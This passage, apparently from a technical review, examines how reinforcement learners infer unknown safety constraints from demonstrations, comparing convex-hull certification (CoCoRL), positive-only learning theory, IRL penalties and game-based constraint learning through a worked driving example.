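Lindner and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that all such policies are unsafe if the experts are optimal for linear rewards and no expert is indifferent between all the demonstrations. Expert *i* likes π_*i* at least as much as every other demonstration and strictly more than at least one. Moving from another demonstration towards π_*i* therefore never lowers the expert's return, and raises it in at least one case. π lies beyond π_*i* in these same directions, so its return is higher than that of π_*i*. The expert would have chosen π if it were safe, so π must be unsafe.

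By Theorem 9, no other policy can be ruled out in this way. For any policy outside these regions, there are constraints and rewards under which every demonstration is optimal and that policy is safe. Policies in the hull are certainly safe, those in the extended regions are certainly unsafe, and the rest are undecided.

The extended regions for O, P and Q contain no attainable policy, because a policy beyond O would need negative shares of both habits, one beyond P would need a negative share of speeding, and one beyond Q would need a negative share of close following. The hull covers 8 per cent of the unit square of attainable points. The other 92 per cent, including (0.4, 0.4), is undecided.

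The program can rule out more if it knows the three drivers' weights. P's weights are (−1, 1) and P's return is 0.4, so any policy with *y* − *x* above 0.4 would have suited P better and must be unsafe. Q's choice rules out every policy with *x* − *y* above 0.4. These policies make up 36 per cent of the square, which leaves 56 per cent undecided. The point (0.4, 0.4) is still undecided, and so is (1, 1), which means speeding and following closely all the time. The three drivers would have made the same choices if the only rule had been that the two shares may not differ by more than 0.4.

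A single perfect expert driver with known weights of (1, 1) would show whether the limits are separate or joint. With separate limits, the driver would go to (0.4, 0.4), which would add that point to the hull. With a joint limit, the driver would stop somewhere on the line between P and Q, which would show that everything beyond that line is unsafe.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies the same reasoning to robots whose equations of motion are known, along with the quantity the demonstrator tries to minimise, such as travel time. Its algorithm takes a safe, optimal path and samples other paths that reduce this quantity further while obeying all the known constraints. Each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The algorithm then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that every demonstrated path avoids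 and every sampled path enters at least once. For example, if a shortcut uses three streets and safe drivers have used two of them, the third must be forbidden.

The method also allows for imperfect experts, but it can then rule out fewer paths. If a demonstrated path may cost up to 10 per cent more than the best safe one, only paths whose cost is more than about 9 per cent below the demonstration's are certain to be unsafe. The warning also applies to Theorem 8. If the driver who sped 10 per cent of the time was merely careless, the program would wrongly classify never speeding as unsafe.

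### The intersection rule

The hull is one case of a general rule. Call a set of policies admissible if, before seeing any demonstrations, the learner considers it a possible true safe set. After seeing them, it can certify exactly the policies that belong to every admissible set containing all the demonstrations:

$$\text{certified set}=\bigcap\,\{F : F\text{ is admissible and contains every demonstration}\}$$

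The true safe set is one of the sets being intersected, so every policy in the intersection is safe. A policy outside the intersection is missing from at least one of these sets, and that set might be the true one.

What the learner can certify therefore depends on its prior knowledge. *On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) describes the extreme case, in which a learner with no prior knowledge of the set it has to learn can infer nothing about objects outside its examples. In the road example, such a learner could not certify even a point halfway between two safe drivers.

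| What the learner knows about the safe set | Certified from P and Q | Certified from O, P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the two points | the three points |
| It is convex | the line between them | the triangle |
| It comes from one limit on a weighted sum | the line between them | the triangle |
| It is convex, and less of a habit is never less safe | the triangle | the triangle |
| Each habit has its own upper limit | the square | the square |

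In the third row, the learner knows that there is only one limit, but not which way it runs. The learner can therefore certify only the intersection of all the half-planes that contain the demonstrations, which is again their convex hull. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, note this for half-spaces in general.

In the last row, P and Q are enough to certify (0.4, 0.4). P shows that the limit on following closely is at least 0.4, and Q shows the same for speeding. Because the limits are assumed to be separate, doing both at once is also safe. The program's regret on the task (1, 1) then falls from 0.4 to zero without a new demonstration. But the guarantee holds only if the true safe set is among the admissible ones. If the real limit is joint, the program will be certified to use twice the allowance.

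The same risk arises in the example of the vet's van. A program that assumes the rules can only close particular roads may certify both spliced routes, including the one that spreads infection.

### When more careful driving counts as safe

One modest assumption removes an odd feature of the plain hull, which rejects drivers for being more careful than every demonstrator. Suppose more of a feature can never make a policy safer. Every cost then has non-negative weights, and the program can certify any policy that has no more of each feature than some mixture of the demonstrations:

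$$\mathbf f(\pi)\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)\quad\text{in every feature}$$

The mixture is safe by the usual proof, and π has no higher cost than the mixture because no weight is negative. In the linear program that checks whether a policy is acceptable, the only change is that equalities become inequalities.

For example, the program that had seen only driver P can now follow closely anywhere from zero to 40 per cent of the time, instead of exactly 40 per cent. Its regret on a task that penalises close following therefore falls from 0.4 to zero. It still can't speed, because P never did.

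The assumption doesn't hold for every feature. Spending less time indicating, for example, doesn't make a driver safer. A designer can apply the inequality only to features that measure a hazard, and require an exact match on the others.

Corollary 1 holds only without this assumption. Lindner and colleagues define a cost as a number between 0 and 1 at every step. If speeding and following closely are the only features, this definition already excludes negative weights, because a step with only the negatively weighted habit would have a negative cost. The corollary would then be false for P and Q alone, since no such cost could forbid the careful driver at (0, 0). The proof needs a constraint that the two shares add up to at least 0.4.

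This constraint can be expressed if one of the features equals 1 at every step. The cost can then be 1 minus the average of the two habits, with a threshold of 0.8. Full occupancy features already provide such a constant, because the total discounted time is the same for every policy. The corollary therefore holds in small environments with occupancy features, but when the features are a short list of hazards, it holds only if a constant feature is added.

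If the rewards are known, the assumption also rules out many policies. If a policy with a speeding share above 0.4 were safe, the same share of speeding with no close following would be safe too, and Q would have chosen that instead. So no safe policy can have a speeding share above 0.4, and P's choice sets the same limit on following closely. Only the half of the small square beyond the triangle remains undecided, which is 8 per cent of all attainable points instead of 56. The program still can't certify the point (0.4, 0.4), which is the far corner of that region.

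### Learning from positive examples

Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s as "learning from positive examples". A learner sees random members of an unknown set, never a non-member, and must work out which other objects belong to it. Safe demonstrations are positive examples.

Natarajan gave an early answer in 1987, recounted in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). His learners must never accept a non-member and must choose their answer from a given list of candidate sets. Such a learner can succeed only if the list is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate. Closure is sufficient if the list is also not too rich, as measured by its VC dimension. The learner then returns the smallest candidate that contains all the examples, which is the certified set from the intersection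 rule.

In a simple case from Natarajan's 1989 paper, something belongs to the set if it meets every requirement on an unknown list. The learner starts by assuming that every possible requirement is on the list, then drops any that a positive example fails to meet. In a driving version, it might begin by requiring a fastened seat belt, dipped headlights and an empty back seat, then drop the last of these when it sees a safe driver with passengers in the back. It ignores negative examples. With ten possible requirements, about 130 random examples are enough to classify 90 per cent of new cases correctly with 90 per cent confidence.

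Boxes defined by a separate upper limit on each feature also form a list closed under intersection, because the overlap of two such boxes is a box. Suppose there are ten features, and each has a group made up of the 1 per cent of safe drivers with the highest values. If the records include at least one driver from each group, the smallest box around the records misses at most 10 per cent of safe drivers. A random sample of 459 safe drivers includes a driver from every group with 90 per cent confidence, whatever their distribution. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that returning the smallest candidate is the best possible strategy for such lists, up to a constant factor.

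Half-planes are not closed under intersection, since two of them can overlap in a wedge. A learner that may return a set other than a half-plane can still return the convex hull of the examples, as CoCoRL does, and never accept a non-member. But the hull may miss almost all members. If the safe drivers' points are spread around a circle inside the safe half-plane, each new point lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, however many there are. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that no learner can learn half-spaces from positive examples alone when there are two or more features. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), the conditions for learning from positive examples stay the same even if members are guaranteed to make up some minimum share of all objects.

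This failure does little harm to CoCoRL on linear tasks when there are many demonstrations. As the demonstrated points fill the circle, their hull approaches the whole disc, and regret shrinks towards that of the best point on the circle. A learner can therefore reject nearly every new safe driver's policy and still find one that is almost as good.

Natarajan conjectured that closure under intersection is necessary even for learners that may accept a few non-members. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this in 2026. Their learner sometimes has to accept one object too many, so it picks the extra object at random from a long list. Any particular non-member has a small chance of being accepted, and the learner is rarely wrong about an object drawn at random.

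That helps little when a program searches for the policy with the highest return, because the search does not draw policies at random. If the accepted set contains one unsafe policy with a high return, the search tends to find it. The relevant version of the problem is therefore the strict one, in which the learner may never accept a non-member.

The result changes if the learner can also ask questions. In the model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a learner sees only positive examples and may not accept any non-members, but it can ask whether a particular object belongs to the set. Hanneke and colleagues show that these questions make half-spaces learnable in any number of dimensions, and that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of features. In the road example, one question about (0.4, 0.4) is enough to tell the two towns apart. Lindner and colleagues suggest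 using the undecided policies as a starting point for a version of CoCoRL that asks such questions. Someone would have to answer them without trying the policy on a real road.

### When the learner may test only what it has already certified

A program with no one to ask could try to learn from its own driving, starting with policies it has already certified. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that acts over *T* rounds and must, with high probability, be safe in every round. After each round, the learner gets a noisy reading of the constraint function at the action it took, which indicates how far that action was from the limit. It discards constraint functions that don't fit the readings and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones, as the intersection rule requires.

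In this setting, regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus that of the best fixed action that is safe throughout. Sridharan and Yoo show that it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. Suppose the learner knows the constraint's exact value at every action in its certified set, but these values don't let it certify any other action. It can never leave the set, because the evidence it needs is available only outside. If every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least *c*, the learner loses at least *c* more than that action in every round, so its regret is at least *cT*.

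A program is in this position if it starts with the triangle around O, P and Q and is told after each trip only whether the trip kept within the limits. Every policy in the triangle is safe in both towns, so every report is the same. If the limits are separate and the task is (1, 1) every day, the program loses 0.4 a day, or 400 after 1,000 days, and is no closer to certifying (0.4, 0.4) than at the start.

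Measuring costs numerically can let the learner certify points that safe demonstrations alone would not. Suppose it knows that the costs are linear and measures them accurately at O, P and Q. If there is a single joint cost, its values are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the learner predicts 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4), twice the allowance. If there are separate limits, the speeding cost is 0, 0 and 0.4, and the cost of following closely is 0, 0.4 and 0. The learner then predicts exactly 0.4 for each cost at the new point, which is within both limits, so it can certify the point.

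Even numerical readings don't help if the initial safe set is too small. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the only action known to be safe is zero, and every possible constraint function has the value zero there. The reading is the same whichever function is the real one, so the learner stays at zero forever. A learner that starts with a ball of safe actions gets information in every direction. For linear losses and constraints, they give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like *d*√*T*/*b*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, *T* the number of rounds and *b* the radius of the ball. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero, but halving the radius doubles the bound.

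The demand for safety in every round causes much of the difficulty. Sridharan and Yoo also consider a learner that only has to keep its total violation small compared with the number of rounds. It may take any action that is safe under at least one remaining constraint function, and if the action turns out to be unsafe, the reading helps eliminate the functions that allowed it. Under standard assumptions about how hard the losses and constraints are to learn, its average regret and average violation both tend to zero, even if it starts with a single safe action. In the road example, this learner would try (0.4, 0.4), which would break the rules in the town with a joint limit.

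## Why a penalty learned from demonstrations is no substitute

Safe demonstrations alone can't certify any policy outside the hull, so a method that allows more on a new task has to rely on something else. One option is to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a penalty from the demonstrations for whatever safe drivers avoid. For a new task, the program adds this penalty to the task's reward and looks for the policy with the highest total, without any constraints. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do that, and the program can leave the hull whenever the reward outweighs the penalty. Much earlier work on learning constraints extends IRL in some way, but Lindner and colleagues prove two results against relying on it here.

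### A price is not a limit

Their Proposition 1 states that in some constrained problems, every reward function that IRL could infer also makes an unsafe policy optimal. The proof uses a single state with two actions. Each action has its own cost of 1, and each cost has a threshold of one half. With γ = 0, only the current step counts, so a policy is safe if it takes each action with probability at most one half. The two probabilities sum to one, so the only safe policy takes each action with probability exactly one half.

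IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated coin toss optimal. If one action scored higher than the other, always taking it would beat the toss, so both actions must have the same score. All policies then have the same return, so always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it uses that action twice as often as the limit allows. This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, whereas in this CMDP every such policy is unsafe.

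Few real problems leave only one safe policy, but the road example has the same difficulty. Driver Q likes speeding and stops at the limit of 40 per cent. With a fixed penalty per step, the best policy is to speed all the time if a step of speeding still scores higher than a step of normal driving, and never to speed if it scores lower. The penalty can make 40 per cent optimal only by exactly cancelling Q's gain from speeding, and then speeding all the time is just as good.

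A penalty does work when the limit is zero. Suppose each step scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so the program's total discounted score from any point on is at most 10. If the program can always avoid a one-way street, a penalty of more than 10 for entering it keeps the program out on every such task, but whoever sets the penalty has to know that the street is forbidden.

### One penalty for several tasks

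Proposition 2 is about a penalty that several demonstrators share, and it holds even if the learner knows each demonstrator's reward. In the coin-toss problem, suppose one demonstrator's rewards for the two actions are (1, 1) and another's are (0, 1). Both toss the coin, since nothing else is safe. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the amounts that the learned penalty adds to the two scores, negative if they make an action less attractive. For the toss to be optimal, the two totals must be equal for each demonstrator:

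$$1+\hat c_1=1+\hat c_2,\qquad 0+\hat c_1=1+\hat c_2.$$

No shared penalty can satisfy both equations, because the left one requires ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ to be equal and the right one requires them to differ by 1.

Kim and colleagues reply in a footnote that this result does not apply to their method, because it scales the learned penalty differently for each task. They are right about this example. Suppose the penalty is 1 on the second action and 0 on the first. With rewards (1, 1), a scale of 0 leaves the scores equal. With rewards (0, 1), a scale of 1 lowers the second score to 0, so the scores are again equal. The coin toss is therefore optimal on both tasks.

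The repair fails if we add a third demonstrator with rewards (1, 0). Let the penalty on the two actions be (*c*₁, *c*₂), and let the program subtract it after multiplying by a scale λ for the task (0, 1) and λ′ for the task (1, 0). The scores are equal on both tasks only if

$$\lambda\,(c_2-c_1)=1\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda'\,(c_1-c_2)=1.$$

If neither scale is negative, *c*₂ must be larger than *c*₁ for one task and smaller for the other. The table gives the scales each task needs, both with a single penalty on the second action and with a separate penalty on each action.

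| Rewards for the two actions | Scale with one penalty, (0, 1) | Scales with two penalties, (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 1 and 0 |

A scale of −1 would turn the penalty into a bonus, and Kim and colleagues' algorithm never lets the scale fall below zero. With two penalties, non-negative scales work for all three tasks. The problem has two constraints, and different tasks are limited by different ones, so the learner needs a separate penalty for each. This example is not an objection to scaled penalties in general, nor does it contradict Kim and colleagues' results, which assume a single true constraint. The example falls outside that assumption because no single constraint could leave the coin toss as the only safe policy.

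Even with the right scales, the coin toss is only one of many optimal policies, which is the tie from Proposition 1. Kim and colleagues' algorithm deals with this tie by using a threshold. It raises the scale whenever the current policy exceeds the threshold, lowers it otherwise, and returns a random mixture of all the policies it found. With the rewards (0, 1) and a limit of one half on the second action, the scale settles around 1, the policies switch between the two actions, and the mixture approaches a coin toss. But the program is then solving a constrained problem again, and the threshold determines how often it takes each action.

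### How large the penalty should be

The right scale depends on how much the new task rewards the limited behaviour. In the road example, each habit has a limit of 0.4. For a task with weights (1, 1), a penalty of 1 on each habit exactly cancels the gain. Suppose the program keeps that penalty for other tasks:

| New task's weights | Weights after the penalty | What the program does | Its return | Best safe return |
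|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | never speeds or follows closely | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | anything, since all policies tie | 0 to 2 | 0.8 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | always does both | 4 | 1.6 |

The same penalty is too high for a less hurried driver and too low for a more hurried one. On the task with weights (2, 2), the program gets a higher return than the best safe return only because it ignores both limits.

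Lindner and colleagues tested three ways of learning a penalty in their gridworlds. They mainly used maximum entropy IRL, which adjusts the weights of a reward function until the resulting policy has the same feature expectation as the demonstration.

- **Average IRL** infers a separate reward function from each demonstration and adds the average of these to the new task's reward.
- **Shared Reward IRL** splits each inferred reward into a private part and a penalty common to all the demonstrators, and learns both at once.
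- **Known Reward IRL** receives the demonstrators' true rewards and learns only the common penalty, so it has information that CoCoRL lacks.

Average IRL relies on the demonstrators' goals cancelling out, so that only the effect of the constraints remains. The goals did not cancel out in the gridworlds, because all demonstrators in a grid had the same twenty goal cells, each with an average reward of 1. The average inferred reward therefore probably attracted the agent to the old goals as well as keeping it away from the limited cells.

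Shared Reward IRL has a different weakness. The demonstrations influence the total reward it infers for each driver, but the learning rates, which the researchers chose, determine how much of that reward counts as the common penalty. In the pseudocode, the penalty and the private part of each driver's reward start at zero. Each update multiplies the same list of numbers by one learning rate to adjust one driver's private part, and by another to adjust the penalty. The penalty therefore equals the sum of the private parts times the ratio of the two learning rates.

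The three IRL methods came closest to being safe when the goals were unchanged, but they still violated the constraints often. In that test, Known Reward IRL earned high returns with unsafe policies. The main text says no IRL method learned safe policies, but an appendix caption describes Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL as unsafe at first, then safe but with poor returns as the number of demonstrations grew.

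Lindner and colleagues also tried maximum margin IRL, which chooses the reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest total margin. In 3 × 3 gridworlds, its policies had slightly higher returns than those from maximum entropy IRL but were less safe.

At the simulated crossroads, IRL again produced policies with decent returns that were often unsafe. The car usually avoided crashes, which would have lowered its return anyway, but it broke limits that conflicted with its reward, such as those on speed and following distance. Violations became much more frequent when the new task was to go straight on. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward. They don't report testing this explanation directly by rescaling the penalty, but the road example shows how such a mismatch can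 arise.

IRL was also slower in this simulation. One experiment took about 20 hours, compared with 5 for CoCoRL, because IRL has to optimise a driving policy again each time it adjusts the reward.

### A penalty that works for one task

A small bonus for acting unpredictably removes the tie in Proposition 1. The bonus is usually proportional to entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. When both actions score equally, the coin toss is the least predictable policy, so it is the only optimal one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study IRL with such bonuses in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner knows the constraints but not the reward.

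They prove that with such a bonus, a constrained problem has the same unique solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward

$$r(s,a)-\sum_j \xi_j\,c_j(s,a),$$

where each constraint has its own non-negative price ξ_*j*. Without the bonus, the best safe policy is still optimal for the penalised reward, but unsafe policies may tie with it.

Suppose speeding is the only habit in the road example, and the bonus equals the entropy of the driver's choice at each step. If speeding has a weight of *w* and a price of ξ, the best policy speeds with probability

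$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\xi)}}.$$

With a penalty of about 1.41, a driver with a weight of 1 speeds 40 per cent of the time. With the same penalty, a driver with a weight of 2 speeds 64 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 only 29 per cent. The bonus makes the solution unique, but it does not make the penalty suitable for other tasks. Proposition 2 still holds, because even with the bonus the coin toss is optimal only if both actions have the same total score.

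A reward with a penalty built in is also misleading when a limit changes. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an expert has rewards of 0 and 2 for two actions and may take the better one at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert takes it exactly that often. IRL that ignores the limit infers a difference of only 1.1 between the rewards. If someone then lifts the limit, the expert takes the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a program using the inferred reward still takes it only 75 per cent of the time. IRL that accounts for the limit can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, because an expert with any stronger preference would also have stopped at 75 per cent.

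### Changes in the environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, for bonuses such as entropy, an inferred reward must match the true reward up to the same constant at every state and action if it is to lead to the right behaviour after any small change in the dynamics and any change in the thresholds. If any reward function is possible, demonstrations from one environment with more than one state can never show that a reward meets this condition.

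The reason is that very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Give each state *s* an arbitrary amount η(*s*), and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s').$$

At each step, the program gains the amount for the current state and loses the discounted expected amount for the next one. When it reaches the next state, it gains back what it lost, on average, so over an endless run all the amounts cancel except the one for the starting state. No policy can change that amount, so *r* and *r*′ rank all policies the same way.

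But *r*′ depends on the transition probabilities *P*. For example, the score for turning into a street may include an amount based on the square at its far end. If roadworks divert the street to a car park, that amount no longer matches what the program receives on arrival. The program may then choose different routes under *r* and *r*′, although both explain the recorded trips equally well.

Assumptions about the reward can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and zero is the only such sum that can also be built from the cancelling amounts and the safety costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the expert's exact behaviour then determines the reward, again assuming a bonus such as entropy. This condition can't be checked in CoCoRL's setting, because checking it requires knowing both the dynamics and the safety costs.

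They tested this in a 36-cell gridworld where the expert could spend at most 2 per cent of discounted time in each of two restricted areas. They let the inferred reward vary either on the 20 boundary cells, which satisfies their condition, or on all 36 cells, which does not. The table shows how far the policy for the inferred reward fell short of the expert's best return, including the entropy bonus.

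| Method | Cells where the reward could vary | Shortfall with the limits in force | Shortfall after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL that knows the limits | 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| IRL that knows the limits | 36 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| IRL that ignores the limits | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| IRL that ignores the limits | 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Among the methods that ignored the limits, the one with the more flexible reward did better while the limits were in force and worse once they were gone. Its reward could account for the restricted areas by giving them low scores, which remained after the restrictions ended. A good fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the program has separated the expert's goals from the limits.

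### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations from different environments can reduce the ambiguity, because amounts that cancel under one set of dynamics usually do not cancel under another. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two experts are enough for transfer to any dynamics if the experts' environments are sufficiently different. With only one expert, the guarantee covers small changes in the dynamics.

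Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose the environment for each expert demonstration. It takes the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses the one that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that after this starting phase, the program's worst shortfall in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations it sees, because parts of the reward that matter there may have no effect in any of the available ones.

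One experiment gave each method 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten small environments, then measured its worst shortfall in return across 1,000 new ones. The shortfall was 0.126 when the program chose the environments from the start and 0.196 when it took them in turn. When it learned a reward from a single environment, the shortfall was 0.244, worse than the 0.200 for copying the expert's behaviour from one environment. The inferred reward needed demonstrations from more than one environment to carry over better than copied behaviour, which is its supposed advantage.

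In another experiment, with 100 mazes, choosing the maze from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

If only one environment is available, the program has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue for averaging them. An arbitrary choice often fails in new conditions, while preparing for the worst reward can be too cautious and hard to compute. Because returns are linear in the reward, the policy that is best for the average reward also has the smallest average shortfall. They derive a formula for the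 average reward over a bounded set of these rewards.

Their program may face additional constraints in the new environment, but the costs and thresholds of those constraints are known. A wrong guess about the expert's reward can therefore lower the program's return without making it break them. When the limits are unknown and a learned penalty is used instead, a wrong guess about the penalty can make the program unsafe.

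Hidden limits also undermine learning from several environments, because Villin and colleagues assume that the same reward explains the expert's behaviour in all of them. The penalty needed to reproduce a limit depends on the dynamics as well as on the task. On a quiet road, a small penalty may be enough to keep a hurried driver within the limit on close following. In dense traffic, keeping a proper distance delays the driver more, so the penalty has to be larger. A single reward with a fixed penalty may then fail to explain the driver's behaviour on both roads, even if the driver's goals and the limit are the same.

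## Learning a constraint with known rewards and other added information

A fixed penalty fails on new tasks because its right size changes with the reward and the environment. A program can avoid this problem by keeping the limit separate from the reward and using the demonstrators' known rewards to infer the limit. If an expert passed up a more rewarding option, as the hurried driver does by taking a longer route, that option probably violated the limit.

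### From 256 possible maps to three

In 2018, Chou and colleagues measured how much this reasoning adds. Their example is a grid of 25 cells, where each task is to take the shortest path from a start to a goal without entering a U-shaped group of forbidden cells. At first, any cell may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2^25 (about 34 million) possible maps. A demonstration shows that the cells on its path are safe. The researchers also listed every shorter path between the same two points, each of which must contain at least one forbidden cell.

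| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the safe paths | Maps that also fit the shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cover 17 cells. Each of the other eight could be safe or forbidden, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible maps. The shorter paths prove that six of the eight are forbidden and that at least one of the remaining two is, which leaves three maps. No further task can distinguish between them, because no shorter path goes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

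The shorter paths never prove that a cell is safe. A map that forbids every unvisited cell always fits the evidence, so the program can certify only the 17 demonstrated cells. It can still combine these cells into new paths, because the method assumes that a path is safe if every cell on it is. If the danger depends on the order of the cells, as in the example of the vet's van, such a path can be unsafe.

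To enter an unvisited cell, the program needs a rule for choosing among the remaining maps. Chou and colleagues tried favouring maps in which neighbouring cells have the same label. This made their maps more accurate, but they point out that it has no guarantee.

Shorter paths also can't prove that states deep inside a large forbidden area are forbidden. A path through the middle has to cross the edge too, so the edge alone could explain why the expert avoided it. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most Δx per step, the method can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the area's edge. That is enough to keep the same robot out, but a robot that takes longer steps might step over the proven strip.

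Chou and colleagues also tested the method on imperfect demonstrations from people steering a simulated car round a box and between trees. The researchers treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstrated path's as certainly unsafe, and assigned a probability of being unsafe to paths with a cost between 90 and 100 per cent of it. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

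### A game between a learner and an opponent

Listing or evenly sampling all the better paths is not feasible for a robot with many joints. Kim and colleagues use a game instead, played between two parts of a program. The learner knows the task's reward function and looks for the policy with the highest return that costs no more than the expert's policy under the current constraint. The opponent then picks a new constraint from a given class of candidate costs. It chooses the cost that best separates the learner's policies so far from the expert's:

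$$c_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{i}\big(J_c(\pi_i)-J_c(\pi_E)\big)$$

Here *J_c*(π) is the expected total of cost *c* under policy π, π_*i* is the learner's policy in round *i*, and π_*E* is the expert's policy. The full algorithm adds a term that keeps the choice from changing too abruptly between rounds.

Driver Q on the long road likes speeding, dislikes following closely and stops at (0.4, 0). Without a constraint, the learner speeds all the time, which puts it at (1, 0). If the opponent can penalize either speeding or following closely, it penalizes speeding, because the learner's share of speeding is 0.6 higher than Q's and neither follows closely. In the next round the learner may speed no more than Q did, so it also ends up at (0.4, 0).

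This constraint covers only the limit that restricted Q. If the next task rewards both habits, the program speeds 40 per cent of the time and follows closely all the time, although the hidden limit on following closely is 40 per cent. Q never wanted to follow closely, so Q's behaviour gives no evidence about that limit. With only Q's demonstration, CoCoRL would have stayed at (0.4, 0).

Theorem 3.1 guarantees that, on the expert's own task, some constraint found during the game leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's return. The policy's true cost may exceed the expert's, but the bound on this excess shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The expert does not have to be optimal, but the true cost must be in the class of candidates. If the class contains only limits on position and the real limit is on speed, the learner can match the expert under every candidate and still follow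 the right path dangerously fast.

When the constraint class fits, the method can be accurate. On the simulated four-legged robot, the learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true one after ten rounds. Kim and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the 2018 method, which was off by 0.246. Because the runs had more than 1,000 steps, they had to replace that method's uniform sampling of better paths with a search over policies, so the result is little evidence of how the original performs on small problems. When random noise was added to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact limits, but the learner still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

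### Why one task forbids everything else

If the candidate constraints are very flexible, as with a neural network, the learned constraint tends to be too strict. Learners commonly receive a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so they occasionally visit every state they can reach. The opponent's score rises whenever it puts a cost on a state that the learner visits and the expert doesn't, because only the learner incurs that cost. The opponent's best choice is therefore to forbid everything the expert did not do.

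Demonstrations of other tasks loosen the learned constraint. Suppose a maze has an upper and a lower corridor, and the only expert uses the upper one. The opponent then loses nothing by forbidding the lower corridor. If another expert uses the lower corridor to reach a different goal, forbidding it would give that expert a cost too. The multi-task version of the game excludes every candidate constraint under which a demonstrated expert exceeds the cost limit, so it rules out forbidding the lower corridor.

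Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where the four-legged robot could walk through walls but incurred a cost of 1 for every step inside one. The experts started from two places on the left and walked to ten goals on the right. A network trained on a single goal learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Neither averaging ten such networks nor taking their strictest value at each point helped. A network trained on all ten goals together approximately recovered the real walls. The learner's policies matched the experts' returns and violations on all ten tasks after one round.

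All ten tasks were in the training data, so the test shows that a single constraint can fit many tasks but does not measure performance on a new one. If a new task's goal lay along a corridor that no expert had used, a learned wall would probably block the way, just as CoCoRL would reject the route.

The method improves on a hull of full occupancy measures because it can join parts of different routes. A constraint on single states lets the robot follow one expert to a junction and another expert from there. This carries the same risk as the vet's spliced routes.

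### Two conditions for new tasks

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint carries over to new reward functions. The stricter one is identification, which means determining the true cost everywhere.

Suppose the two habits on the long road share a single limit of 0.4. Two drivers who like both habits equally stop at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1). CoCoRL accepts only the line segment between these points. Suppose the program is also given the drivers' rewards and told that both are perfect experts and that there is exactly one limit. Both drivers would have gone further if they could, so both must be on the boundary of the safe set. The only straight line through both points is *x* + *y* = 0.4, so the program can accept everything on or below it. On a task that rewards only speeding, its return rises from 0.3 to 0.4. It can also avoid both habits entirely, which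 CoCoRL would not allow with these two demonstrations.

The extra reach comes from assuming there is only one limit. If a separate rule restricts speeding to 30 per cent, both drivers comply with it and are still optimal. But the program draws the same line as before and chooses (0.4, 0), which exceeds the 30 per cent limit.

Identifying the constraint takes many more experts with full occupancy measures. Lemma 3.2 requires as many experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 500 in a grid of 100 cells with five actions. All of them must be optimal and use up the limit, and none may be a mixture of the others.

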